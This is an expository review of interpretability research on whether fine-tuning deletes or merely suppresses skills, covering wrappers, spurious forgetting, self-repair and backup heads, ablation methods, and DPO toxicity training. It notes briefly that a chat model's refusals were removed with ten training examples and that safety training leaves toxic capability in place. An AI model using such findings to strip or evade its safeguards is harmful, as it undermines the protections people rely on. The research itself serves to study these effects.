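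## Fine-tuned networks whose old skill returns when a few neurons are pruned

The experimenters silenced a capability on purpose in the autoencoder and the formula networks. Fine-tuning a network on a new task often stops it from performing an old one as a side effect. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues asked what happens to the old skill. Fine-tuning might delete it, strengthen another skill that takes over, or add what they call a wrapper, a small change on top of the old skill that alters its output. They conclude that fine-tuning usually adds a wrapper, but their results show that this depends on the learning rate and on how the new task relates to the old one.

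### Networks that count letters

The first networks came from Tracr, a library that converts a human-written program into transformer weights, so Jain and colleagues already knew how the networks computed their answers. One network counted the letter a in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count b. Another sorted the letters of a string and returned the fifth largest, and they fine-tuned it to return the letter at a different rank.

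Compiled networks don't get their skills from training, so Jain and colleagues also trained transformers of about 3 million weights on strings from a formal grammar. Such a grammar is a set of rules that expand symbols into other symbols until only letters remain. Each string came with a task, such as counting the letter a in the last 40 positions or finding the position of the sixth a. They pretrained the networks on five types of task, then fine-tuned them on a single task, such as counting b. They also varied how often the letter to count was b in the pretraining counting tasks.

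An old skill is *strongly relevant* to a new task if a simple transformation of its result gives the correct answer for every possible input, and *weakly relevant* if it does so only for the fine-tuning examples. To create weak relevance, Jain and colleagues inserted a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the training data but not in general. They made b occur exactly one more time than a in a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings. On those strings, a network that can count a could give the right answer by adding 1, without learning to count b.

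The table shows accuracy after 200,000 steps of pretraining and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. All the networks counted "a" almost perfectly before fine-tuning.

| Counting tasks in pretraining that asked for b | Fine-tuning strings with the correlation | Counts a | Counts b, ordinary strings | Counts b, correlated strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 10.2% | 99.8% | 79.7% |
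| 0.1% | all | 17.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 30% | none | 97.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| 30% | all | 41.2% | 19.6% | 100% |

The network in the second row has learned the shortcut, so its answers about b are always right when the correlation holds and always wrong when it does not. It also seems to have lost the ability to count a, although its answers about b apparently depend on that ability. The old skill survives largely because of the experiment's design. This network's new task needs the count of a, whereas the autoencoder lost its suppressed feature when no other output needed it. The first row is a harder test of the wrapper idea, because that network actually learned to count b and had no obvious use for the count of a.

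### How the search chooses neurons

Jain and colleagues looked for wrappers by pruning, a form of ablation that permanently sets weights to zero. Let L be the loss on the old task. Setting a weight w to zero changes L by approximately −w·∂L/∂w, so the score

w·∂L/∂w

predicts how much the loss will fall. For a neuron, which they define as one row of a weight matrix, the score is the sum over the row. They computed all the scores once, removed the highest-scoring weights or neurons together and did no further training.

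In the inhibited two-weight network from the first section, with loss ½(y − 4)², each of the inhibitor's two weights scores 16 and each of the two original weights scores −16, so the search picks the inhibitor. Removing either inhibitor weight lowers the loss by 8, from 8 to 0, rather than by the predicted 16, because the formula ignores the curvature of the loss, but the ranking is still right.

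Pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored good performance on counting a in the grammar networks that had rarely counted b in pretraining, but only if fine-tuning had used correlated strings and a small learning rate. Accuracy on b fell correspondingly. In the compiled counter, removing one weight raised accuracy on a by over 60%, again only after fine-tuning on correlated data.

### Whether pruning uncovers the skill or builds it

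The search for weights to prune uses correct answers to the old task, so it could build the skill by finding a lucky combination of weights to remove. This is implausible for the compiled counter, because choosing one weight out of a million supplies only about 20 bits of information, and removing a weight adds no new machinery for finding and counting letters. A network could also gain accuracy by always giving the most common count, but Jain and colleagues found that the pruned counter still gave many different answers.

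The same search also failed in some networks. At the two higher learning rates, it found a wrapper in the grammar networks with little pretraining on b only if the fine-tuning data contained the correlation. If pruning could easily build a counter for a, it should also have worked in the networks fine-tuned without it. But Jain and colleagues do not report pruning a network that had never learned to count a, a control that would show directly how much of the skill the search can create.

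Another of their experiments avoids the problem because it involves no search. They pretrained networks with three different markers for the counting task. One marker appeared with every letter and the other two only with *a*. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*, using only the first marker. The networks could no longer count *a* when given that marker, but they counted it perfectly when given either of the others, provided that pretraining had included enough examples of counting *b*. The fine-tuned networks must still have had the skill, since their weights were the same whichever marker was used.

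In animals, too, a second brain lesion can restore an ability lost to the first. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* describes the Sprague effect, which Sprague reported in cats in 1966. A large lesion at the back of one side of the brain caused blindness in the opposite half of the visual field. Sprague could partly reverse this by removing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head towards targets, on the side opposite the lesion, or by cutting the connection between the two colliculi. Losing an ability after damage therefore does not prove that everything capable of supporting it has gone. But the effect is not evidence that the original machinery survived, because the damaged cortex did not recover and the cats regained only some ability to detect and turn towards objects, which other pathways can support. According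 to *Seeing without a Scene*, inactivating the neurons of the opposite colliculus without damaging the fibres that pass through it does not produce the effect, because the inhibition comes from another region, the substantia nigra, and only passes through the colliculus. Similarly, a pruned neuron may only be passing on suppression that starts elsewhere in the network.

### Probes and revival

Jain and colleagues trained linear probes to read the count of *a* from the output of each of the six blocks in the grammar networks. In most settings the probes did about as well as on the pretrained network. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, they could still read the count easily, even when the network no longer output it. At 10⁻⁵, probe accuracy fell only in networks that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining. At 10⁻⁴ it fell further, especially in those networks. Probe accuracy also rose with the share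 of correlated strings, as expected if the shortcut keeps the count of *a* in use.

Longer pretraining could also protect the old skill, because a network that can already do the new task needs to change less during fine-tuning. When 10% of the counting tasks involved counting b, networks counted b with 15.8% accuracy after 50,000 pretraining steps and 99.9% after 200,000. Fine-tuning on uncorrelated strings at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ then reduced accuracy on a to 10.9% after the shorter pretraining, but only to 85.3% after the longer.

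To test whether the old skill could be revived, the experimenters fine-tuned the networks again on the original task. The control was a network that had learned to count "b" in pretraining and was now learning to count "a" for the first time. Because the control could already count a letter, any faster learning in the fine-tuned networks was more likely to come from the old skill than from general features. The fine-tuned networks recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps when the skill was strongly relevant and in about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. The control took 4,500 steps and needed the larger of two learning rates. Relearning in a third fewer steps is evidence that something survived, but it is much less striking than a recovery after pruning a few neurons. Retraining restored the skill about as quickly in networks that had been trained to give wrong answers when asked to count "a".

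Jain and colleagues repeated the tests on language models with 91 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a plot twist and compared them with a control model that had seen no such stories in pretraining. One fine-tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/16, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories. The loss on twist stories is better evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps it fell in the fine-tuned models to a level that the control never reached. Probing also showed that fine-tuning had removed little of the information about whether a story had a twist.

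### Where the wrapper account fails

High learning rates could destroy the compiled skills. After fine-tuning on uncorrelated strings at a learning rate of 0.1, the compiled counter was 100% accurate at counting b's and 0% accurate at counting a's, and further training on a's did not revive the old attention pattern. After fine-tuning at 0.01, further training did revive it. The failed attempt used a much smaller learning rate than the fine-tuning, as the method required, so it is weaker evidence of deletion than a failure at several rates would be.

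Fine-tuning the compiled sorting network at a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.01 distorted the part that sorts the letters. The network kept its sorting only at 0.0001, where it changed just the position it read and reached about 91% accuracy on the new task. The grammar networks' old skill could be revived even after fine-tuning at the highest rate Jain and colleagues used for them, so no single learning rate separates wrappers from deletion.

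The wrapper account also fits the network in the first row of the table poorly, because its old skill was probably damaged but not gone. At that network's learning rate, pruning found no wrapper in networks fine-tuned without the correlation, and a probe recovered the old count less accurately. These networks still had an advantage over the control when retrained.

### Spurious forgetting

Similar results soon appeared for factual knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* for a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within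 150 steps.

Retraining the model on questions about half of the old facts restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100% when done after those first 150 steps, and to 96% when done at the end of training on the new people. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them. Freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, which suggests that changes in those layers caused much of the loss.

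Zheng and colleagues also removed a chat model's refusals with ten training examples and restored them with ten others. This is weaker evidence, because the second ten demonstrated the refusals being tested. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that such reversals are easy because training for a task mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

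Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that old facts can even come back without any retraining on them. In their experiments, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned new facts and then slowly declined. To explain this they built a small network that stores each fact as a link from a key, the subject of the fact, to an answer. The key for fact i is

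kᵢ = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all facts share, eᵢ is specific to the fact and α sets how much the keys have in common. A training step on one new fact also moves the hidden state of every old fact, in proportion to the overlap of their keys, which is roughly α. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, these movements point the same way. The old facts shift together towards the new answers, and their own answers lose out, although the differences between the old facts barely change.

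The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the part that identifies an individual fact. This does little harm while the model is still wrong about the new facts, but once it has learned them individually, the shift interferes and training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the average change in the logits removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

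Palit and colleagues then tested a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B. They removed the strongest direction of the fine-tuning change from each weight matrix. This largely restored the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. When the new facts concerned real products, the old facts never recovered during training, but the edit still restored most of them. Unlike pruning, the edit requires the original weights, and subtracting the whole change would trivially restore everything. But one direction per matrix has little room for many separate facts. Also, once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version was more accurate on the old facts than the unedited model had been at the same accuracy on the new ones. This is good evidence that the old facts survived fine-tuning, though it comes from one pretrained model.

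Other repair methods provide less evidence of what survived fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) also uses the original weights, to repair a model that lost much of its mathematical ability during medical fine-tuning. *HyperRepair* (2026) adds a small generated network to each fine-tuned model and recovers 93.4% of the original models' average general score, but the added network may supply some of the lost ability itself.

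### From suppression to loss

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed fine-tuning for long enough to see a suppressed skill decay. They trained transformers on a grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on strings that omitted some of these expansions. In the main experiment, the share of omitted expansions in the networks' output fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. The networks could still interpret an omitted expansion when it appeared in the input, and its internal representation stayed close to that of the retained expansions. The ability to interpret omitted expansions and the similarity between representations began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more training.

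The time to suppression was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to representational loss was proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take 10 times as long and the loss of the representation 100 times as long. This is expected if suppression is steady movement in one direction and the later loss is random drift. After t steps of size η, steady movement covers a distance of ηt, while random drift typically covers only η√t. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

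This may explain part of the learning-rate effect in Jain and colleagues' grammar networks. If the same scaling held there, 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁴ would cause as much drift as 100 million steps at 10⁻⁶. Finding a wrapper after brief fine-tuning at a low rate would then not guarantee that the old skill survives longer training or a higher rate.

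## Language models that compensate for removed parts

In some of the fine-tuned networks that Jain and colleagues studied, pruning a few neurons brought back an old skill. Removing part of a pretrained language model often gives a less clear result, because every later component receives different input and may change its output. These changes can make up for part of the loss within a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), with no change to the weights. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make an important component look dispensable. Language models also contain components that normally lower the score of the right answer, so a rise in that score when a component is removed is not enough to show that training had hidden a capability.

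### A circuit for choosing a name

The first known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They scored the model by its logit for the right name minus that for the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time.

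The model finds the answer in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John. Three name-mover heads then attend to Mary and write to the residual stream in the direction that raises Mary's logit.

The experimenters found the name movers with a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names, copied one head's output from that run and let the copy affect the logits without passing through any other head. Patching any of three heads sharply reduced the logit difference, and patching either of two others increased it. These two negative heads attend to Mary as the name movers do, but they lower Mary's logit.

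When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the search on the damaged model, found heads that now wrote Mary's name to the output, and called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Only four of these closely resembled name movers before the removal. Two others had copied both names equally, and the remaining two had mostly copied John.

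The backups also make it hard to tell whether an account of the model is complete. A list of components could reproduce the model's answers and still omit all the backups, so Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the full model and from their 26-head circuit and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class such as the name movers. But the circuit still lacks something the model can use. When they searched for the removals that would separate the two most, they found sets that left the logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

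### Copy suppression

The two negative heads seem to make the model worse at this task. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's answers less confident because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then studied one of the heads, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10), on ordinary web text and found a more specific function.

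Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", because the word has already appeared. The residual stream at "and" now points partly towards "love".
2. L10H7 matches this prediction against the earlier text and attends to the previous "love".
3. The head writes to the stream in a direction that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

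McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps in the model's weights. They calculated that, for 95.72% of the vocabulary, if the stream predicted a single token, the head would attend to that same token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's predictions across web text.

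In the name task, the name movers predict Mary, and Mary is already in the sentence, so the negative heads suppress the right answer. On web text as a whole, however, one of these heads, L10H7, improves the model's predictions. Removing its direct effect shifts the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The head is thus a normal part of a working model, although an experimenter who knew only the name task might think training had added it to block the answer.

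Copy suppression also produces self-repair. Without the name movers, there is no strong prediction of Mary to suppress, so the negative heads lower Mary's logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this weaker suppression. The backup heads also compensate, by doing more of the name movers' work. They attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, and more when the name movers are gone.

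Both effects can build up gradually. *Copy Suppression* covered mainly GPT-2, but *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the open research model Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the net response of the backup heads grew and copy suppression weakened, almost disappearing by the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups probably react to indirect changes too.

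### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that require recalling a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of the model's top-ranked token.

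They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit when all other outputs stay fixed. It is easy to calculate because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output and let every later layer recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it.

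Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. Some attention layers contributed more. For example, attention layer 20 did so when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18. Many late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical creature that regrows severed heads. It was strongest at middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the removed layer was early, later attention layers did most of the compensating, but by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

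Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

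They also give a small model that is useful for separating suppression from redundancy. A first component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a second component adds f:

y = x + f

Two simple networks each output x + f, where x is the first component's output, normally equal to u, and f is the second component's output. In the first network, f = −x, so the second component cancels the first and the output is 0. In the second network, f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, so the output is u. Setting x to 0 changes neither output, so an ablation that has no effect is consistent with both networks. In the first, the information never reaches the output, and an experimenter would have to remove the second component to reveal it. In the second, the output still carries the information after the ablation because the second component supplies it as a backup.

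### Measuring self-repair

Both earlier studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned to ordinary text and removed single heads rather than whole layers. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that does not show up in the output:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing it gives a ΔDE of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for three fifths of the loss.

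Rushing and Nanda removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn and averaged the results over 1 million tokens of the model's training text. For many heads, mostly in later layers, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They found the same in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. Repair was partial on average, so ablation usually still detects an important head but underestimates its effect.

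Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which is odd at first sight. That model runs attention and MLP side by side, so no head or MLP comes after the last attention heads. Only the final layer normalisation does. This step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head that writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes it larger, so removing the head makes the stream smaller. The divisor drops to S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

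Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. This is almost the same result as in the previous example, even though no other component has responded to the loss. A 2% change in the divisor has this effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

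Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, based on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They had to cap extreme values to get this average and treat it as a rough indication. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restores only part of the direct effect, layer normalisation accounts for more than 30% of the repair. The rest of the repair comes from later heads and MLP layers, and the paper gives no single figure for their share.

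Within the MLP layers, a few neurons do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons often lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less after the ablation, like the late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

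Compensation varies much more between tokens than the averages suggest. On some tokens the model hardly compensates, while on others it overcompensates, so the correct logit is higher without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to what happened when the head was removed. This is less surprising if several unrelated mechanisms produce the repair, because nothing makes their combined contribution depend on the size of the effect removed. The effect of normalisation depends on how large the logit already is, copy suppression depends on whether the predicted word has appeared before, and different neurons lower the logits of different tokens.

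To explain why later heads compensate, Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer improves on a running guess. Several heads may then be able to do the same job, and the first to do it removes the need for the others. In support, they report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text, and that these heads start to do so in the name task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Against this, they note that some heads with basic functions, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

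### The choice of replacement value

Layer normalisation also makes the result depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the removed component. If the divisor shrinks, the remaining components are magnified. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this happened for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head had the largest direct effect.

| Ablation | Replacement | Divisor shrank on | Main drawback |
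|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% of tokens | Can change the size of the stream a great deal |
| Mean | The component's average activity over a set of inputs | 98.75% | Keeps whatever those inputs have in common |
| Resample | The component's activity on a different input | 90.66% | Varies with the input chosen |

Zero ablation can make a component that helps the answer look like one that suppresses it. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to that logit. The head was in the last attention layer, so only normalisation can have caused this.

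Mean ablation requires a suitable set of inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names. If they had used the original sentences, the average would still have passed later heads the information that one name was repeated, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. Resample ablation avoids averages that no real input would produce, but a single replacement can be misleading. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially among them. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the layer normalization divisor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

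### Finding backups by ablating twice

A backup that does nothing in the intact model is difficult to find before the main component is removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that finding one can be impossible in principle. They construct a case in which an inactive backup and an irrelevant component have the same activity, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero, so any score that uses only these quantities must rank them equally.

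Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads:

score(u) = E(u, main heads removed) − E(u, main heads present)

E measures how much removing head u changes the model's output, with more weight on changes that affect likely tokens. A head that is always important gets a low score because the subtraction cancels its usual effect, while a backup head gets a high score.

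On the name task in GPT-2 small, this score identified the eight documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, which damaged the model about as much as removing the name movers, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the score depended on the loss of the name movers in particular. Holding the normalisation divisor fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983, which rules out normalisation as the source of the result.

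The same paper provides better evidence than the 2022 study that the backups cause the repair. On its prompts, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads that the new score ranked highest instead lowered it by 0.90, which suggests that the 2022 list omits some heads that take part in the repair.

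Results outside this circuit were weaker. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a known circuit worked better than adding random ones, but it beat adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. Across four kinds of circuit, the scores correlated only weakly with direct measurements of which heads performed the repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

Other recent work questions whether researchers should look for a capability in single components. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, trained small additions to the weight matrices in every layer of Llama-3.2-1B until the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones on a chosen task. One task was choosing between names, as in GPT-2's circuit. They report that this removes the target capability and largely spares others, and they take the size of each layer's additions as a sign of how strongly that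 layer encodes the capability. But the original weights stayed frozen, so removing the additions would restore the capability completely. By the definitions used here, this is suppression, and a large addition in some layer may only mean that the layer was a convenient place to interfere with the output.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies how models answer correctly when part of the input is missing or wrong, and treats this as a separate problem from self-repair. Garg and Beck removed up to all eight heads from one layer at a time in a small transformer trained on number sequences. Averaged across layers, the model handled damaged input almost as well as before. This suggests that the ability does not depend on a particular group of heads within one layer, although the average could hide a layer that matters more.

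### Regrowth through retraining

Self-repair happens immediately and ends as soon as the experimenter restores the removed component. A network can also recover through further training, which changes its remaining weights. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) studied this kind of recovery in DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. Lo, Cohen and Barez fine-tuned the models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked all neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models on the same task.

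DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines the share of the names it marked that were correct with the share of all names it found, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning. Retraining for two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915, and eight passes brought it to 0.928. The concept of place names also seemed to have moved between layers. The last layer held 22% of the neurons that responded most selectively to place names before pruning and 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%.

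Neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, the words it responded to most still included those two, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed for relearning, but caution that the relation between old and new responses is unclear.

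The speed of recovery does not show that anything specific to place names survived. The models originally learned the whole task in three epochs, so relearning most of it in two is not much faster. The paper does not include a fair comparison, which would take a pretrained model that had never learned the task, prune it in the same way and train it on the same data.

Pruning also probably did not remove place names in particular. Removing half of DistilBERT's neurons lowered its score for place names by 95% and its score for all kinds of names by 96%, so it damaged the whole task almost completely. In DistilGPT2, pruning the selected neurons reduced the overall score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random reduced it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the selected neurons mattered most, pruning them should have lowered the score more than random pruning did.

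The evidence on which layers relearned the concept also has problems. Pruning removed the most neurons from DistilBERT's last layer, so fewer were left there to relearn it. Lo and colleagues adjust for the number of surviving neurons, but this may not remove the bias. For DistilGPT2, the last layer's share of selective neurons before any pruning is 26% in one experiment and 7% in the other, although both started from the same kind of model. The paper is good evidence that a network can recover its performance on a task after losing half its neurons, but much weaker evidence about which parts take over.

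### Ablation as a test for suppression

Removing L10H7 raises the logit of the right name, but GPT-2 small already gives the right name almost every time, so the head weakens the capability without hiding it. Even when a behaviour is missing before the ablation, an experimenter needs negative controls like those for the autoencoder, because layer normalisation can also raise a score without restoring any knowledge.

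When a missing behaviour returns after an ablation, self-repair doesn't undermine the conclusion that the network still had the machinery for it, because a backup that supplies the answer within one forward pass must already have been in the network. But self-repair makes it harder to tell which machinery survived, since the behaviour may come from a backup rather than from the components that originally produced it.

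Failure to bring a behaviour back is much weaker evidence, because suppressors can have backups. When McDougall and colleagues removed the negative head L10H7, a second negative head, L11H10, often compensated. Without L10H7, the copied word is still strongly predicted at the later head, which then suppresses it more. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, if a head lowers a logit by 0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and most of the head's effect does not show up in the ablation. An experimenter who removed such heads one at a time could miss both, as with the two redundant inhibitors in the opening section's example.

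Removing suspected suppressors together would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The two-stage ablation used by Gong and colleagues needs only two measurements per candidate once the experimenter has found a first suppressor. They tested it only on heads that support a behaviour, so we don't yet know whether it would find hidden suppressors as reliably.

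## Toxic text avoided by a model that can still produce it

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to stop it producing unwanted text, such as insults and slurs. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 Medium before and after such training. The weights of the neurons that make toxic words more likely had hardly changed, but these neurons fired less. Later work also finds that the weights barely change, but that these neurons explain only a small part of the reduction in toxic text.

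### Keys and values

Each neuron in an MLP layer has a key vector k, which it compares with the residual stream x, and a value vector v, which it adds to the stream. The layer's output is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ)vᵢ = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

where f is the non-linear function and mᵢ is the neuron's activity. The key determines when the neuron fires and how strongly, and the value determines what it writes. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each key matches a pattern in the text and that its value stores the words likely to follow.

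Suppose a neuron has activation m and output vector v, and a token has vector e in the model's vocabulary. The neuron's direct effect is to multiply the token's probability by exp(m(e·v)), before the model rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If m = 2 and e·v = 0.5, the factor is about 2.7. Because e·v depends only on the weights, researchers can list the tokens a neuron promotes without running the model.

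To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish toxic from harmless comments, using the final residual stream averaged over each comment. The probe was 94% accurate on new comments. Because the probe is a direction in the stream, they could compare it with every value vector in the model, and they selected the 128 closest to it in direction. The closest of these promoted recognisable groups of related words, such as swear words, insults about intelligence and sexual terms.

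They then subtracted some of these directions from the final stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.453 for the original model, 0.245 after subtracting the probe's direction and 0.305 after subtracting the value vector of a single neuron in layer 19. They chose how much to subtract based on how it affected general prediction error, so they may have removed far more of the vector than that neuron ever adds. The result shows that the direction affects toxicity, but it doesn't show how much of the model's toxicity comes from the neuron.

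### Training on pairs of continuations

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. Each example consists of a prompt w, a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected continuation y₋. The loss is the average over examples of

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

P = π(y₊|w) / π₀(y₊|w)

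N = π(y₋|w) / π₀(y₋|w)

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a continuation, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the ratios count. (DPO papers call the frozen copy a reference model, but it is not one in the sense used here, because it has learned to produce toxic text.)

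At the start of training, P and N are both 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626. Like other losses based only on outputs, it can fall without deleting the model's ability to produce toxic text.

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while the toxicity probe steered it towards toxic text. Using the same probe to create the training data and select the toxic neurons could make those neurons look more central than they are. The model stopped improving after training on 6,000 to 7,000 pairs. Its average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose slightly from 21.7 to 23.34. For the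 prompt "Holy", the most likely next word changed from a swear word to "cow".

### An offset in the residual stream

Training hardly changed the model's weights. Every set of weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. Yet the toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues examined were less active on the same prompts after training. Since their keys were almost the same, the residual stream reaching them must have changed.

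The experimenters subtracted the original model's residual stream entering an MLP layer from the DPO-trained model's. At layer 19, this difference, which they call an offset, was similar across prompts and moved the stream away from the region where the layer's most toxic neuron fires. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons.

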